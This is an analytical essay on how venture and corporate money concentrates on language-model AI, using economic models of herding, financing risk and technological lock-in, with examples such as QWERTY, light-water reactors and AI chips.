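Much of what these databases call venture funding doesn't come from venture capital firms. American startups received about $732 billion between January 2025 and June 2026, while US venture funds raised $147 billion in new money over the same period. Some of the difference will be money that the funds had raised earlier, and some came from abroad. But PitchBook also counts investments by hedge funds, government-owned investment funds and ordinary corporations as venture deals, and NVCA (2026) reports that such investors supplied a growing share of the total in 2025.

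KPMG puts corporate venture investment at $149.1 billion worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. The regional totals in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2’26* (2026) add up to about $226 billion, which would make the corporate share two thirds. Corporations themselves probably paid a smaller share, since such counts often include the full value of any round in which a corporation took part. If a technology company put $5 billion into Anthropic's $65 billion round, for example, the whole $65 billion could count as corporate.

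Some corporate investors are also suppliers. Radical Ventures finds that the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in more of the newer AI laboratories than any venture firm has. These laboratories spend a good part of the money on computing, often on Nvidia's chips, so some of it returns to Nvidia as sales. Stanford calls the arrangement among chipmakers, language model developers and cloud companies a "somewhat circular economy". Such an investment may make sense for Nvidia, but it is weaker evidence that Nvidia judged the laboratory's approach better than the alternatives, because Nvidia gains from almost any approach that uses a lot of chips.

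Venture data also leave out what large companies spend on their own laboratories. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion in 2022, equal to about a quarter of all US venture funding for AI that year. The omission matters because some corporate laboratories have worked on a wider range of methods than the startups that get the most venture money. DeepMind's best-known programs, for instance, play Go and StarCraft and predict the shapes of proteins. A company can pay for such work out of its profits for years without raising money from investors, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much it spends on each approach.

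Fewer people now decide where the remaining, more traditional venture money goes. Three firms (Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund) raised 48% of all new money for US venture funds in the first half of 2026. Only 81 first-time funds closed in the first nine months of 2026, which puts the year on course for the lowest number in a decade. A founder with an unfashionable idea therefore has fewer new investors to pitch, although a large fund could in principle support several different approaches at once.

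### Estimating the share for other approaches

The best available starting point is Radical Ventures' count of money raised by companies that develop their own AI models. It puts the frontier labs, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, at nearly $400 billion in total. A second group of newer laboratories pursuing general intelligence has raised $15 billion. The newer group's share of the two combined is

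$$\frac{15}{400+15}\approx 3.6\%.$$

Radical Ventures' investments include World Labs and Decart, which it offers as examples of world model companies, and Inherent, which aims to build AI systems that improve their own design. The firm would benefit if other investors came to see such companies as the next Anthropic. Funding totals are harder to slant than forecasts, but the firm also chose the categories used to group the funding.

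Those categories don't separate language models from everything else. The $15 billion group includes teams that left frontier labs, some of them to build their own language models. It also includes companies such as Inception Labs, whose models generate text by diffusion, producing a whole block at once and refining it over several passes instead of adding one piece at a time. Such models add more to the variety of architectures than to the variety of approaches. Nobody has published how much of the $15 billion went to language models. If half of it went to companies building any kind of language model, the share for other approaches would be about 1.8%.

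A broader definition raises the share. Radical counts $40 billion for all of the forty or more new laboratories led by researchers, including those with narrower goals than general intelligence. Counting all of that as money for other approaches would give 40 out of 440, or about 9%, which is certainly too high because some of these laboratories build language models. But the $40 billion also leaves out companies such as the self-driving car developer Waymo, which alone has raised $27.1 billion. Waymo's funding is relevant to whether investors will pay for AI that isn't a chatbot, but much less relevant to whether the language model has rivals as a general-purpose system.

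The $400 billion also doesn't all go to language models, since a frontier lab can spend part of its funds on world models or robots without disclosing how much. A fair guess for the share going to companies with a different approach is therefore 2% to 9%, and most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as different.

The totals also combine older investments with recent ones. Model developers outside the frontier labs raised less than $1 billion a quarter until early 2024, and the newer laboratories then raised roughly $37 billion in a single year. Other approaches now get far more money than they did three years ago, though their share is still small.

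### What the label "AI" covers

A better estimate would need a database that recorded what each company was building, which the main ones don't. In its report on the first half of 2026, PitchBook lists fifteen of America's most valuable private startups and gives thirteen of them the industry tag "AI & machine learning", including the payments company Stripe, the payroll company Rippling and the betting market Polymarket. These companies surely use AI, but if tags like these determine what PitchBook counts in its AI total, part of the 86% paid for payment systems and payroll software.

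Counting only generative AI gives a much smaller number of deals. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026), which uses S&P Global data, reports about $70 billion across 18 generative AI deals in the second quarter, with nearly all of the money coming from Anthropic's round. PitchBook, by comparison, counted 3,258 AI deals in the United States over six months.

Databases that divide AI companies into types tend to do so by what the product is for. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) separates general-purpose platforms from tools for particular industries and from autonomous machines. A language model and a world model could both be general-purpose platforms, while a robot might run on either. Researchers interested in technique have had to work around this. To find out which industries were related to deep learning, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos trained a model on Crunchbase's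 company descriptions in *Deep learning, deep change* (2019) and used it to predict which industry each research paper was closest to. This can show that a paper on image recognition resembles a camera company's business, but not which methods the company uses.

Many AI startups don't develop AI models. Stanford and colleagues note that founders can now build on an existing model without training their own, and the same researchers expect a record number of companies, more than 10,000, to raise their first venture money in 2026. Ten thousand companies selling services based on the same three or four language models would offer many different products but add almost nothing to the range of AI approaches being explored.

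A dollar of funding also doesn't buy a fixed amount of research. Radical Ventures estimates that computing takes well over half of a newer laboratory's spending, including the cost of running finished models for customers as well as training new ones. Suppose two laboratories each employ 100 researchers at $1 million per person a year. One spends $10 billion on computing to train and run a large language model, and the other spends $50 million testing a method that needs far less computing. Their budgets are $10.1 billion and $150 million, a ratio of about 67 to 1, though the same number of people work on each approach. Comparing budgets would exaggerate the gap in research effort. It would still be a fair measure of how far each laboratory can take its idea, and if the second method also needs large-scale training to work well, the difference in funding may decide the outcome.

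## Why investors copy one another

Nearly all investment in companies that develop AI models goes to those with much the same approach, and one possible reason is that investors copy one another. Economists have worked out how an investor can gain, or at least escape blame, by copying others, even though investors as a group would choose better if each relied on their own judgement.

### Following earlier choices

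*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge favours A by 51% to 49%, but 99 of the 100 have each had a private tip that B is better. The one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she relies on the common knowledge and also chooses A. She would have done so whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and follows the same reasoning, as does everyone after. All 100 end up at A. If the second person had trusted her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

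*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains imitation as an informational cascade, which begins when a person does best by copying earlier choices and ignoring their own information.

Their simplest model applies equally well to technologies. Suppose investors choose in turn between two kinds of AI that seem equally promising. Each investor runs a private trial that favours the better one 70% of the time. Investors can see what earlier investors chose, but not their trial results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

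The first investor follows their own trial. The second does too if it agrees with the first investor's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance that both pick the better technology is

$$0.7\times0.7+0.7\times0.3\times\tfrac12=0.595,$$

and the chance that both pick the worse one is

$$0.3\times0.3+0.3\times0.7\times\tfrac12=0.195.$$

In the remaining 21% of cases they split.

A third investor who sees two matching choices can't tell whether the second came from a trial or a coin. The second investor joins the first 85% of the time if the first was right and 65% of the time if the first was wrong, so the odds that both are right are

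$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.85}{0.65}\approx 3.05.$$

If the third investor's own trial points the other way, the odds drop to about 1.3 to 1, which still favours following the first two. The fourth investor knows that the third would have followed regardless, so is in the same position, and every later investor copies too. If the first two split, the third investor starts afresh, and a cascade eventually begins.

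About a quarter of these cascades (0.195 out of 0.79) end with investors choosing the worse technology. A thousand investors in a cascade therefore choose the better technology about 75% of the time, hardly better than one investor with one trial. Ten investors who shared their results and followed the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

A respected investor who goes first can make this worse. If the first investor's trials are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, every later investor copies the first. The market's choice then depends on a single trial and is right 71% of the time.

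Cascades are also easy to break, because so little information supports them. In this example, one public test that contradicted the crowd would make the next investor act on their own trial again, even if the test was right only 60% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 people whose private information is right 75% of the time end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time when they have no public information. With an average of ten public results, that rises to 98%.

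Real investors have more information than those in the model. They talk to one another, they can wait, and they pay more for a popular startup, while the cost of investing in the model is fixed. Experiments also suggest that professionals copy less than the theory predicts. Powers's *Following the crowd* reports on a laboratory study of traders in which 46% followed their private view and 19% ignored it to follow the herd.

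### Failing in company

Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions commit it for about ten years, and successful investments usually take seven to ten years to pay out (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, 2021). A manager may well have to raise the next fund before anyone knows how the last one did, so reputation matters a great deal.

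*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who worry about their reputations may copy others and ignore substantial information of their own. This is rational for the manager, although it is wasteful for society. In the paper's model, some managers have useful information and others have worthless information, and nobody knows which kind any manager is. Those with useful information tend to see the same evidence, so agreeing with another manager makes a manager look competent.

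An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are skilled. The skilled ones all see the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time, while the others do no better than chance. Two managers each choose between two technologies, only one of which will succeed. An outsider who assumes that both acted on their own information would estimate the second manager's chance of being skilled as follows.

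| Second manager's choice | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 64% | 53% |
| Different from the first manager's | 47% | 20% |

Managers look better when they agree with others, whether the investment succeeds or fails. A manager who fails alone loses most of their reputation, while one who fails alongside others looks slightly better than before, because shared bad luck is a plausible explanation. An outsider who suspected copying would give less credit for agreement. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the original paper, show that reputational herding can occur in the same model even if skilled managers don't see the same evidence.

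The argument applies less well to venture capital than to pension fund management, because venture investors expect most of their investments to disappoint. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, cite an estimate that 85% of venture returns come from 10% of investments. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search, and its stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. Bessemer, a rival firm, says on its website that it turned down a chance to meet Google's founders. With returns this large, an investor can gain a lot by backing a good company that others reject. But a manager may also fear missing the next Google more than losing money on a bad startup, and that fear can draw everyone into the same few companies.

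### Needing the next investor

An investor may think a neglected technology is better and still refuse to fund it. Most startups need several rounds of funding, so the first investor has to consider whether anyone will fund the next one. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) use "financing risk" to mean the risk that later investors will stop funding a startup even though its prospects, if fully funded, haven't changed.

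The numbers behind their graphs make a useful example if read as millions of dollars. Each round costs $100 million. It leads to a sale of the company 50% of the time and to failure 20% of the time, and otherwise the startup needs another $100 million to try again. A buyer pays $300 million if investors are keen on such startups by then, but only $100 million if they are wary, because the founders have nowhere else to go. Either mood has an 80% chance of lasting until the next round, and investors want a 10% return per round. If nobody invests when the mood is wary, the startup's value after subtracting the cost of funding it is

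$$V_{\text{keen}}=\frac{0.5\,(0.8\times300+0.2\times100)+0.3\times0.8\,V_{\text{keen}}}{1.1}-100\approx 23$$

in a keen market, and

$$V_{\text{wary}}=\frac{0.5\,(0.2\times300+0.8\times100)+0.3\times0.2\,V_{\text{keen}}}{1.1}-100\approx -35$$

in a wary one. The first investor should therefore pay in a keen market and refuse in a wary one, although the technology is identical. If everyone could count on later investors to continue, the same startup would be worth $50 million more than its funding cost. Whichever belief investors hold about one another, acting on it makes it true.

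This result depends on the lower sale price. If a wary market only threatened later rounds, an investor would still fund any round that was worthwhile by itself.

Having more money solves the problem only if the investor has a great deal more. An investor with enough for two rounds will still stop before the second if the market is wary, because that round is then a bad investment. Only an investor who could fund rounds indefinitely is safe. At a 10% return, that takes ten times the cost of a round, or $1 billion here. Investors can also provide the money for several rounds at the start, but then they can't stop if early results are bad. The option to stop is worth most when the idea is very uncertain, so financing risk does the most damage to the most experimental startups.

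Having few late-stage investors can also lead early investors to back the same startups. Janeway and colleagues summarise research by Bernstein and co-authors, who found that as very large late rounds became common after 2014, fewer startups got early funding, especially in the industries where late-stage money grew most. Their explanation is that when a few late-stage investors have a lot of money, they make bigger investments instead of more of them, so early investors favour the startups most likely to be chosen. AI today fits this pattern only partly, because late-stage money is very concentrated but PitchBook's analysts still expected a record number of American startups to raise their first venture money in 2026.

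### Testing for herding in venture capital

Measuring how closely investors' choices match is much easier than finding out why they match. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003) distinguish herding in the broad sense, where people's behaviour converges, from a cascade, where people ignore their own information. Part of Bikhchandani and Sharma's review, *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), assesses how well earlier studies had identified herding.

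*Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds a measure of herding among Chinese venture capital firms and uses regressions to look for its causes. It finds that herding exists and that good news about fundamentals helps drive it. But good news would attract investors to an industry even if none of them knew what the others were doing, so this result is consistent with firms responding independently to the same news as well as with copying.

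Buchner, Mohamed and Schwienbacher (2019), in *Herd behaviour in buyout investments*, found that among funds that buy established companies, smaller ones followed the largest quarter, but mostly when markets were shrinking and less new money was coming in. If venture capital works in the same way, copying may be more common in a downturn than in a boom.

Investors who know an industry well have less reason to copy others. According to Janeway and colleagues, Paul Gompers and co-authors found in venture data from 1975 to 1998 that the investors who knew an industry best invested more in it when its share prices rose, and that their results didn't suffer. That looks more like a sensible response to public information than herding.

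In the largest of these tests, published in 2013, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tracked 12,285 American startups that received their first funding between 1985 and 2004, to see how those funded in a boom had fared by the end of 2010. Startups first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile by number of first fundings) had a 20% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 35% for those first funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile). But among the startups that went public, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on their first day of trading (the median for all startups that went public was $151 million). They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

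Investments made during booms had both bigger failures and bigger successes, which suggests that investors were taking more risks. If they were merely following one another into bad companies, the successes should have been smaller too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also found the pattern when they compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet periods, so new, inexperienced investors entering the market don't explain it.

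Venture capital booms might go with riskier startups simply because booms occur when risky new technologies appear. "Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation" tested this using the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Pension funds often invest in buyout and venture funds together, so buyout fundraising tends to rise and fall with venture capital for reasons unrelated to new inventions. The effect of booms on risk-taking was larger when the paper isolated that part of the boom. Rhodes-Kropf, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT Sloan that in hot times the usual companies still get money and "new, more radical things" do as well.

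This is good evidence that plentiful money encourages risk, but not that it increases variety. The larger successes also don't necessarily pay for the extra failures. Only the most experienced investors seem to have made money from their more novel choices in booms.

### How much copying is there in AI?

Investors have two reasons to back language models without copying anyone: the models improve steadily as they get larger, and customers pay for them. By late 2025 Anthropic expected to reach annualised revenue of $9 billion by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

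High valuations are weaker evidence, because a valuation is largely the opinion of the previous investors. An investor who counts both revenue and a valuation based on that revenue counts the same information twice. *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers* (2025) argues that startups use their best-funded competitor as a benchmark when negotiating how much to raise, so a large round at one company could lead to a larger round at another without any news about the technology. Still, an early investor profits from a high valuation if they can sell at that price.

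In the cascade model, a few contrary public results are enough to send investors back to their own judgement. New AI results appear every few weeks, so a pure cascade should be hard to sustain. However, most of these results concern language models. If nobody has paid to test an alternative at a similar scale, no result could break the cascade, and investors may know a lot about language models without knowing whether they are better than the alternative.

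Some investors defer to respected people. The Information reported that Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was discussing a $30 billion valuation before it was a year old, with no immediate plans for a product. Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, announced her company Thinking Machines Lab in a post that explained little about its approach. Investors could not have judged either company by its sales. Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet, is evidence of his ability, but every investor sees the same record.

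Financing risk probably matters most for alternative architectures. Axios noted that even the smartest approach will fail without billions of dollars in infrastructure. In TechCrunch's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1.03 billion to build world models*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun explained that the company is starting with fundamental research and doesn't expect the quick revenue of an ordinary AI startup. Raising $1.03 billion at the start is one of the defences against financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe. A less famous founder with an equally good idea would probably have to raise a little at a time and hope that investors stayed interested.

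Large technology companies offer a partial test of whether financing risk is the main reason for backing language models, since they can pay for research out of their profits. If it were, they should have spread their money much more widely. Some do work on alternatives. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have projects on simulated worlds, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures, according to Transformer. But Google also reorganised its research to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though it did not need outside investors. It may have been copying a rival, or ChatGPT may have shown it something important about language models.

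### Telling copying from shared information

The most useful evidence of copying would be private records of what investors thought before they knew what others were doing. Venture firms often write a memo on each proposed investment. If partners rated a language model company poorly, learned that a leading firm had invested, and then invested without any new technical information, they were copying. They were not copying if they had already rated the company highly. Researchers would also need the memos on companies that the firms rejected, because firms can also copy one another by turning down a good idea that nobody else wants.

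Where investment memos are unavailable, researchers could study withdrawals that have nothing to do with a startup's technology. Suppose a well-known investor withdraws from several world-model startups because its own pension-fund clients need cash. The withdrawal is not evidence about world models, so investors who rely on their own information should stay. If they leave too, they are either copying or worried that the startups will struggle to raise their next round. Investors rich enough to fund a startup by themselves don't have that worry, so if they also leave, copying is the more likely explanation. To look for reputational motives, researchers could compare how fund managers invest their clients' money with how they invest their own savings.

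In March 2026, LeBrun predicted that companies would soon call themselves world models to attract funding. He had an interest in saying so, since he was also telling investors that AMI Labs was "fundamentally different" from the companies he expected to imitate it. Researchers could also test whether investors respond to the name itself. They could collect startups' descriptions of themselves from before and after that date, find those that adopted the term, and check their papers, code and job advertisements to see whether the work had changed. If companies that changed only their description then raised more than similar companies that kept their old one, investors were responding to the name.

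A new name can also reflect a real change. Fortune (2026) calls "physical AI" another tech industry buzzword, and a roboticist it interviewed, with more than forty years in the field, described it as an evolution of what people used to call robotics. But he also said that some of the advances behind chatbots now help robots. "World model" is an even looser term, covering both programs that generate realistic video and systems that predict the results of an action, so a video company could honestly adopt it. Investors who wanted to fund an alternative to language models would have to find out which of the two a company was building.

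## How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

Investors who copy one another can change their minds when better evidence arrives, but a technology's early lead can be harder to reverse because each adopter may make it more useful to the next. Suppliers find cheaper ways to build it, workers learn to use it, and other products come to depend on it. A rival then has to make up for these advantages before its own merits can win adopters.

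### A race between two technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models how chance can decide which of two technologies wins. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters.

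Suppose one type of adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, the other type values them the other way round, and each earlier adoption adds 0.5. If $n_A$ people have already chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, someone who naturally prefers B will choose A anyway when

$$8+0.5\,n_A>10+0.5\,n_B,\quad\text{or}\quad n_A-n_B>\frac{10-8}{0.5}=4.$$

Once A leads by five, therefore, everyone chooses A and its lead only grows. The same happens to B if it gets five ahead.

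*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the competition between two technologies, A and B, as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a player bets until one side has all the money. A's lead over B moves up or down by one at random, depending on which technology the next adopter prefers, until one technology takes over. This takes 25 adoptions on average if people who find the two equally attractive follow their natural preference. A and B start with equal chances, but the first person to choose A raises its chance of winning to 60%, and a lead of three raises it to 80%, although neither technology is better.

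The effect of a subsidy also depends on its timing. When A leads by five, people who naturally prefer B value A only 0.5 more than B, so a subsidy of 1 would bring them back to B. When A leads by 20, the gap is 8, and it widens with every further adoption of A. Using an earlier version of the model, Arthur concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that a small subsidy to the loser would then achieve nothing, while a large one could drive out the leader. A government that wanted to keep both technologies in use would struggle to set the right amount.

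Two competing technologies can both survive if the gains from adoption run out early enough, or if users have different needs. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle more grades of cotton.

### How the better technology can lose

In the example so far, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters have the same preferences and B improves faster than A. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reprints the payoffs, some of which appear below.

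| Previous adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 31 |

The first person can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That choice slightly raises what A offers the next person, while B still offers 4, so everyone who follows also chooses A. If the values rise evenly between the columns, 100 people who all choose A get a total of about 1,495, while 100 who all chose B would have got about 1,885. But B's total would have overtaken A's only after about sixty people, because B's early adopters would have got less than they would have from A.

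Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that anyone who knew these numbers could profit by correcting the mistake. Suppose a company owns B and nobody owns A. The company could pay the first adopter 6 to make up the difference, the next 5.7, and so on down to nothing by the twenty-first, for a total of about 63. After that, B is worth more than an untried A, and the company could charge the next 80 adopters a total of up to about 950 for the difference.

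This solution needs an owner who can foresee the payoffs and collect the later gains. A company that spent heavily to prove a new AI architecture might see competitors copy the published idea. It would also have to commit the money before knowing whether the architecture resembled B or was simply worse than A.

### Keyboards and reactors

The best-known real case is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged his machine's keys around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 typewriters with this layout, and new designs soon made the jamming irrelevant. One competing keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

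In David's account, QWERTY won because touch typing arrived in the late 1880s and teachers taught it on QWERTY machines. Offices bought typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of competing designs began to offer QWERTY as well.

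How much anyone lost is less clear. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such large gains was dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman told Puffert that it was about 10%. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) even concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced. But critics of David's account have not shown that typing schools were unimportant, so QWERTY may well owe its success to those schools even if typists lost little.

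Nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to AI, because their performance depends on years of engineering. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Robin Cowan's 1990 study, which Puffert summarises, traces the design to nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear power mattered more politically than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained far more experience with light water than with other designs, which made it the sensible choice for each new plant.

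Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that other reactor designs might have been better with the same amount of development. Those designs never received it, so his argument depends on an estimate of how much they would have improved. Any argument for a neglected AI architecture must depend on a similar estimate.

### Was the mistake avoidable?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, accept that early choices can last. Sometimes this does no harm because the alternatives were no better, and sometimes people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only when people knew of a better, feasible option and still failed to take it. They conclude that claims of such failures in private markets have no empirical support.

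The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute the story that Sony's Betamax video recorder lost to VHS despite being better. They point out that VHS used a larger cassette, so it could always record for longer at a given picture quality. Buyers cared about that because early Betamax tapes lasted only an hour. Betamax's admirers were judging it by the wrong feature, and someone who compares AI architectures on a single measure could make the same mistake.

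Britain's small coal wagons are harder to dismiss as an example. Puffert cites research by Peter Scott which found that replacing them with modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the coal mines owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced most of the old wagons. The change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Nobody has worked out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the law earlier, so the case may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

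Defenders of path dependence mostly reply that the standard leaves out what interests them. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objects that a process can depend on its history without being inefficient, and says inefficiency was never his main concern. Puffert adds that people choosing a new technology rarely know how it will develop, so they can make a costly mistake that nobody could have corrected at the time.

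Harmful lock-in in AI seems most likely to happen because nobody knows what each architecture would be worth after another ten years of work. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a government would not have known which one to choose either. But a government can pay for tests without choosing a winner, and Arthur's model suggests that tests do more good before one architecture's lead has grown.

### What the leading AI methods have accumulated

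Arthur's model applies to AI only if wider use makes a method more valuable. This happens in several ways, and they don't all favour the transformer in particular.

Chips are the clearest case. A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each needs its own multiplication. None of these multiplications depends on another, so a chip can do many at once. This is dense matrix multiplication, in which almost every number in a large grid takes part. Graphics chips, originally made for video games, turned out to be very good at it, and later AI chips are even better.

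In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. According to Klinger and colleagues, after deep learning won, investors paid for more data and computing infrastructure, which made deep learning stronger and attracted further investment.

Spiking neural networks may be among the architectures that lost out. Their units respond only when their inputs change, as brain cells do, which saves a great deal of energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) report in *Should attention be all we need?* that researchers have known of these networks since the 1990s but seldom use them, largely because they run badly on standard hardware. If only 2% of a network's multiplications are needed at any moment, it does a fiftieth of the work of a dense network, but on a chip that is 100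 times slower at scattered calculations than at dense ones, it still takes twice as long.

Some ideas are neglected for reasons other than hardware. Brain cells transform each input before adding the inputs together, while artificial neurons add the inputs first and then transform the sum. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that programmers could often copy the brain's order by changing one line of code, yet few have done so. They attribute this to a lack of interest in imitating biology.

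Software can hold back an idea even when the chip could handle it. Machine learning programmers rarely write chip instructions themselves. They combine ready-made routines that specialists have spent years making fast. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google used the capsule network to show what happens when no routine fits. In this architecture from Hinton's group, each unit passes on a small grid of numbers instead of a single number. The grid might describe the position and angle of an object's part. Simple code for the central calculation ran reasonably well on an ordinary processor. But on AI chips, programmers had to build the calculation from routines meant for other purposes, and the chip wasted much of its time copying and rearranging data.

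Slow experiments cost more, so researchers run fewer of them and have less chance to find out how to improve the method. The poor results of capsule networks are therefore weaker evidence against the method than they seem, though it might have failed even with better software.

Knowing transformers opens up more jobs than it once did, which makes AI researchers somewhat like David's typists. Vision and language used to need different architectures and training, but transformers now work for both, and Fishman and Hancox-Li report that vision researchers feel able to read language papers easily. But switching is easier for AI engineers than it was for typists, who had to give up a habit to change keyboards. An engineer who can train a transformer already knows most of what is needed to train another neural network.

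Data and practical know-how also vary in how well they transfer between architectures. A company that has collected and cleaned trillions of words can use them to train any language model. That text is much less useful for training a robot's world model, which needs records of actions and their results. Know-how includes knowing which settings keep a large training run stable and which early signs predict failure. Some of this knowledge is specific to one architecture, and much of it is never published.

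The table gives a rough judgement of how much would survive a change.

| What has built up | Moving to another neural network for text | Moving to symbolic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Most, if it also uses large matrix multiplications | Little |
| Fast routines | Some | Little |
| Trained staff | Most | Some |
| Collected text | Nearly all | Some, as a source of facts and rules |
| Know-how about training | Some | Little |

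The transformer is probably easier to replace than deep learning, because a new text architecture could keep most of the transformer's advantages. To do so, it would have to use calculations that current chips do well, which limits the designs worth trying.

AI companies train new models every few months, so they get more chances to switch architectures than the people in Arthur's model, who choose once. But they don't replace their chips, software and staff each time, and anything new has to work with what they keep. Railways kept George Stephenson's track gauge for a similar reason. They replaced worn track and wheels at different times, so each replacement had to match what was already there. Stephenson had taken the gauge from the coal tramways where he learned his trade, and over half the world's railways still use it.

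### Who can afford to test an alternative

The companies that have invested the most in large neural networks also have most of the computers that could be used to test alternatives. In a 2020 study that Klinger and colleagues cite, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed described a "compute divide" separating these companies and their elite university partners from smaller institutions.

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), which they later wrote with Neil Thompson, quantifies industry's advantage. About 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts notable models, a broader group than the largest, and finds that industry produced nearly 90% of them in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

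University researchers can still invent architectures and test them at small scale. But if a method shows its strengths only in large models, a company has to agree to test it at that scale, and the company might not publish the result if the method fails.

Concentration could also make switching easier. The coal wagons lasted partly because ownership was divided, so no single owner would have gained from replacing them all. Google designs AI chips, writes the software that runs on them and trains its own models. If it found a much better architecture that needed a different chip, it could change all three and keep the savings. A startup with the same architecture would have to persuade a chipmaker to build a chip before there was demand for it.

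### New chips and AI-written code

The choice of chips is widening. In November 2026 the startup Marlowe raised $277 million to build data centres around chips from companies such as Etched and AMD instead of relying on Nvidia alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marlowe raises a $277M seed to run AI*). It plans to run each kind of AI task on the hardware that suits it best. Its first site, with Etched chips, opens in December and will mainly serve a large AI coding company.

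Marlowe's data centres will do more for competition among chipmakers than for variety in AI. They are for running finished models, not training new ones, and customers will bring the models they already have. The company also says that tuning every layer of its system, from the chips up, can improve performance and cost by a factor of two to three. If so, a new architecture without any tuning would have to be inherently two to three times as efficient as existing ones to match them.

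AI systems that write low-level code could reduce that handicap. Barham and Isard's capsule network needed a fast routine that no specialist had a reason to write, and a program that could produce one overnight would have removed the obstacle. So far the leading methods have benefited too. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, had sped up a matrix multiplication routine for its Gemini models by 23% and shortened their training by 1%. A neglected method probably has more to gain, because specialists have already made the popular routines fast, but someone still has to devote computing time to it.

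Chips specialised for transformers reinforce that architecture's lead. Etched designed its first chip, Sohu, announced in 2024, to run transformers faster by giving up the ability to run other kinds of network. If the chips in Marlowe's data centre follow that design, they will reduce Nvidia's dominance of the chip market but make the transformer harder to displace.

Suppose a new architecture needs half as much computing as a transformer for the same result, and so costs half as much to run on general-purpose chips. If a specialised chip then cuts the cost of running transformers to a fifth, the new architecture costs two and a half times as much to run as a transformer, although neither design has changed. Its supporters would need their own specialised chip to regain the advantage, and a chipmaker would want to see many customers before designing one.

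## What publication data show about the range of methods

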